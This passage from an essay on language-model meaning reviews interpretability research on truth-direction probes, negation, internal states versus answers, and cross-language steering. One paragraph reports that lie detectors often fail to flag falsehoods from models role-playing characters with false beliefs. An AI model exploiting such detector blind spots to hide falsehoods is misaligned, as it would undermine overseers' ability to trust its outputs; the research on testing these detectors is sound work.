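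Results also depend on which layer of the model a detector reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), detectors trained on plain facts were nearly perfect on plain facts from layer 4 on. On negations, they were almost perfectly wrong between layers 4 and 10, scoring nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers they worked on both. Apparently the model first represents that the words belong together and only later processes the "not". This can't fully explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end.

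#### Present inside, missing from the answer

A model can also hold information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used d′ to measure how well a detector or an answer separates true statements from false ones, where d′ is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. Zero means no separation, and a negative value means the groups are reversed.

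Before the extra training, OLMo 2 and another open model, Apertus, answered "False" to almost every negated statement. Yet detectors trained on negated statements separated true ones from false ones about as well as the measure allows. After training on example answers, OLMo 2's d′ for its own answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36, while the detector's stayed at 4.54. On negated statements, the d′ of detectors trained on plain statements changed sign, from −1.28 to +0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to +3.05 in Apertus. Before the extra training, then, the models' general truth direction seems to have tracked whether a city and a country belong together. A model that answers wrongly on an unfamiliar combination may still have combined the parts but not used the result.

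Lie detectors are themselves trained models, and they can pick up accidental associations too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models that had been told to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier detectors it tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the same character gave both right and wrong answers. A detector that handles negation correctly may still confuse what is true with what the current speaker would believe. Finding out requires training data that separates the two.

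#### Changing the state instead of reading it

A successful detector shows that the information is in the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it, which is what Titus asks for. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the internal state and watch the output. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) did this with negation. It found a direction for negation from English sentences, then used that direction to add or remove negation in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Across all the models tested, adding negation worked at least 85.6% of the time and removing it at least 88.0%. The method mostly carried over to natural sentences, where removal succeeded in at least 86.5% of cases, except in Vietnamese with one Llama model, where it succeeded in 65.0%.

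Anthropic reported a similar result for opposites in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the active internal features were specific to one language, but those for smallness and oppositeness were largely shared. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model instead gave a word meaning "little" in each language.

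These experiments are the best evidence so far that models apply reusable rules, since a part learned from one language has the same function in another. They also partly meet Titus's standard, because what the feature stands for predicts the effect of changing it. A defender of the statistical explanation could answer that "not" and its translations simply occur in similar patterns. Nobody has yet shown that this explanation would predict the results less well.

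Bender and Koller's objection is harder to answer by examining the network's internals. They say meanings must have interpretations, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true against a model of the world. A direction in the network's activations would come close to meeting this requirement if it tracked truth even when sentences were negated or translated, or when the network was playing a role. However, a network trained only on text would be testing sentences against what people had written about the world.

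Sharing a concept across languages also does not guarantee that facts will transfer, as Goldman and colleagues showed. Negation and opposites are common in every language, but the name of Brad Pitt's German dubbing actor may appear in only one.
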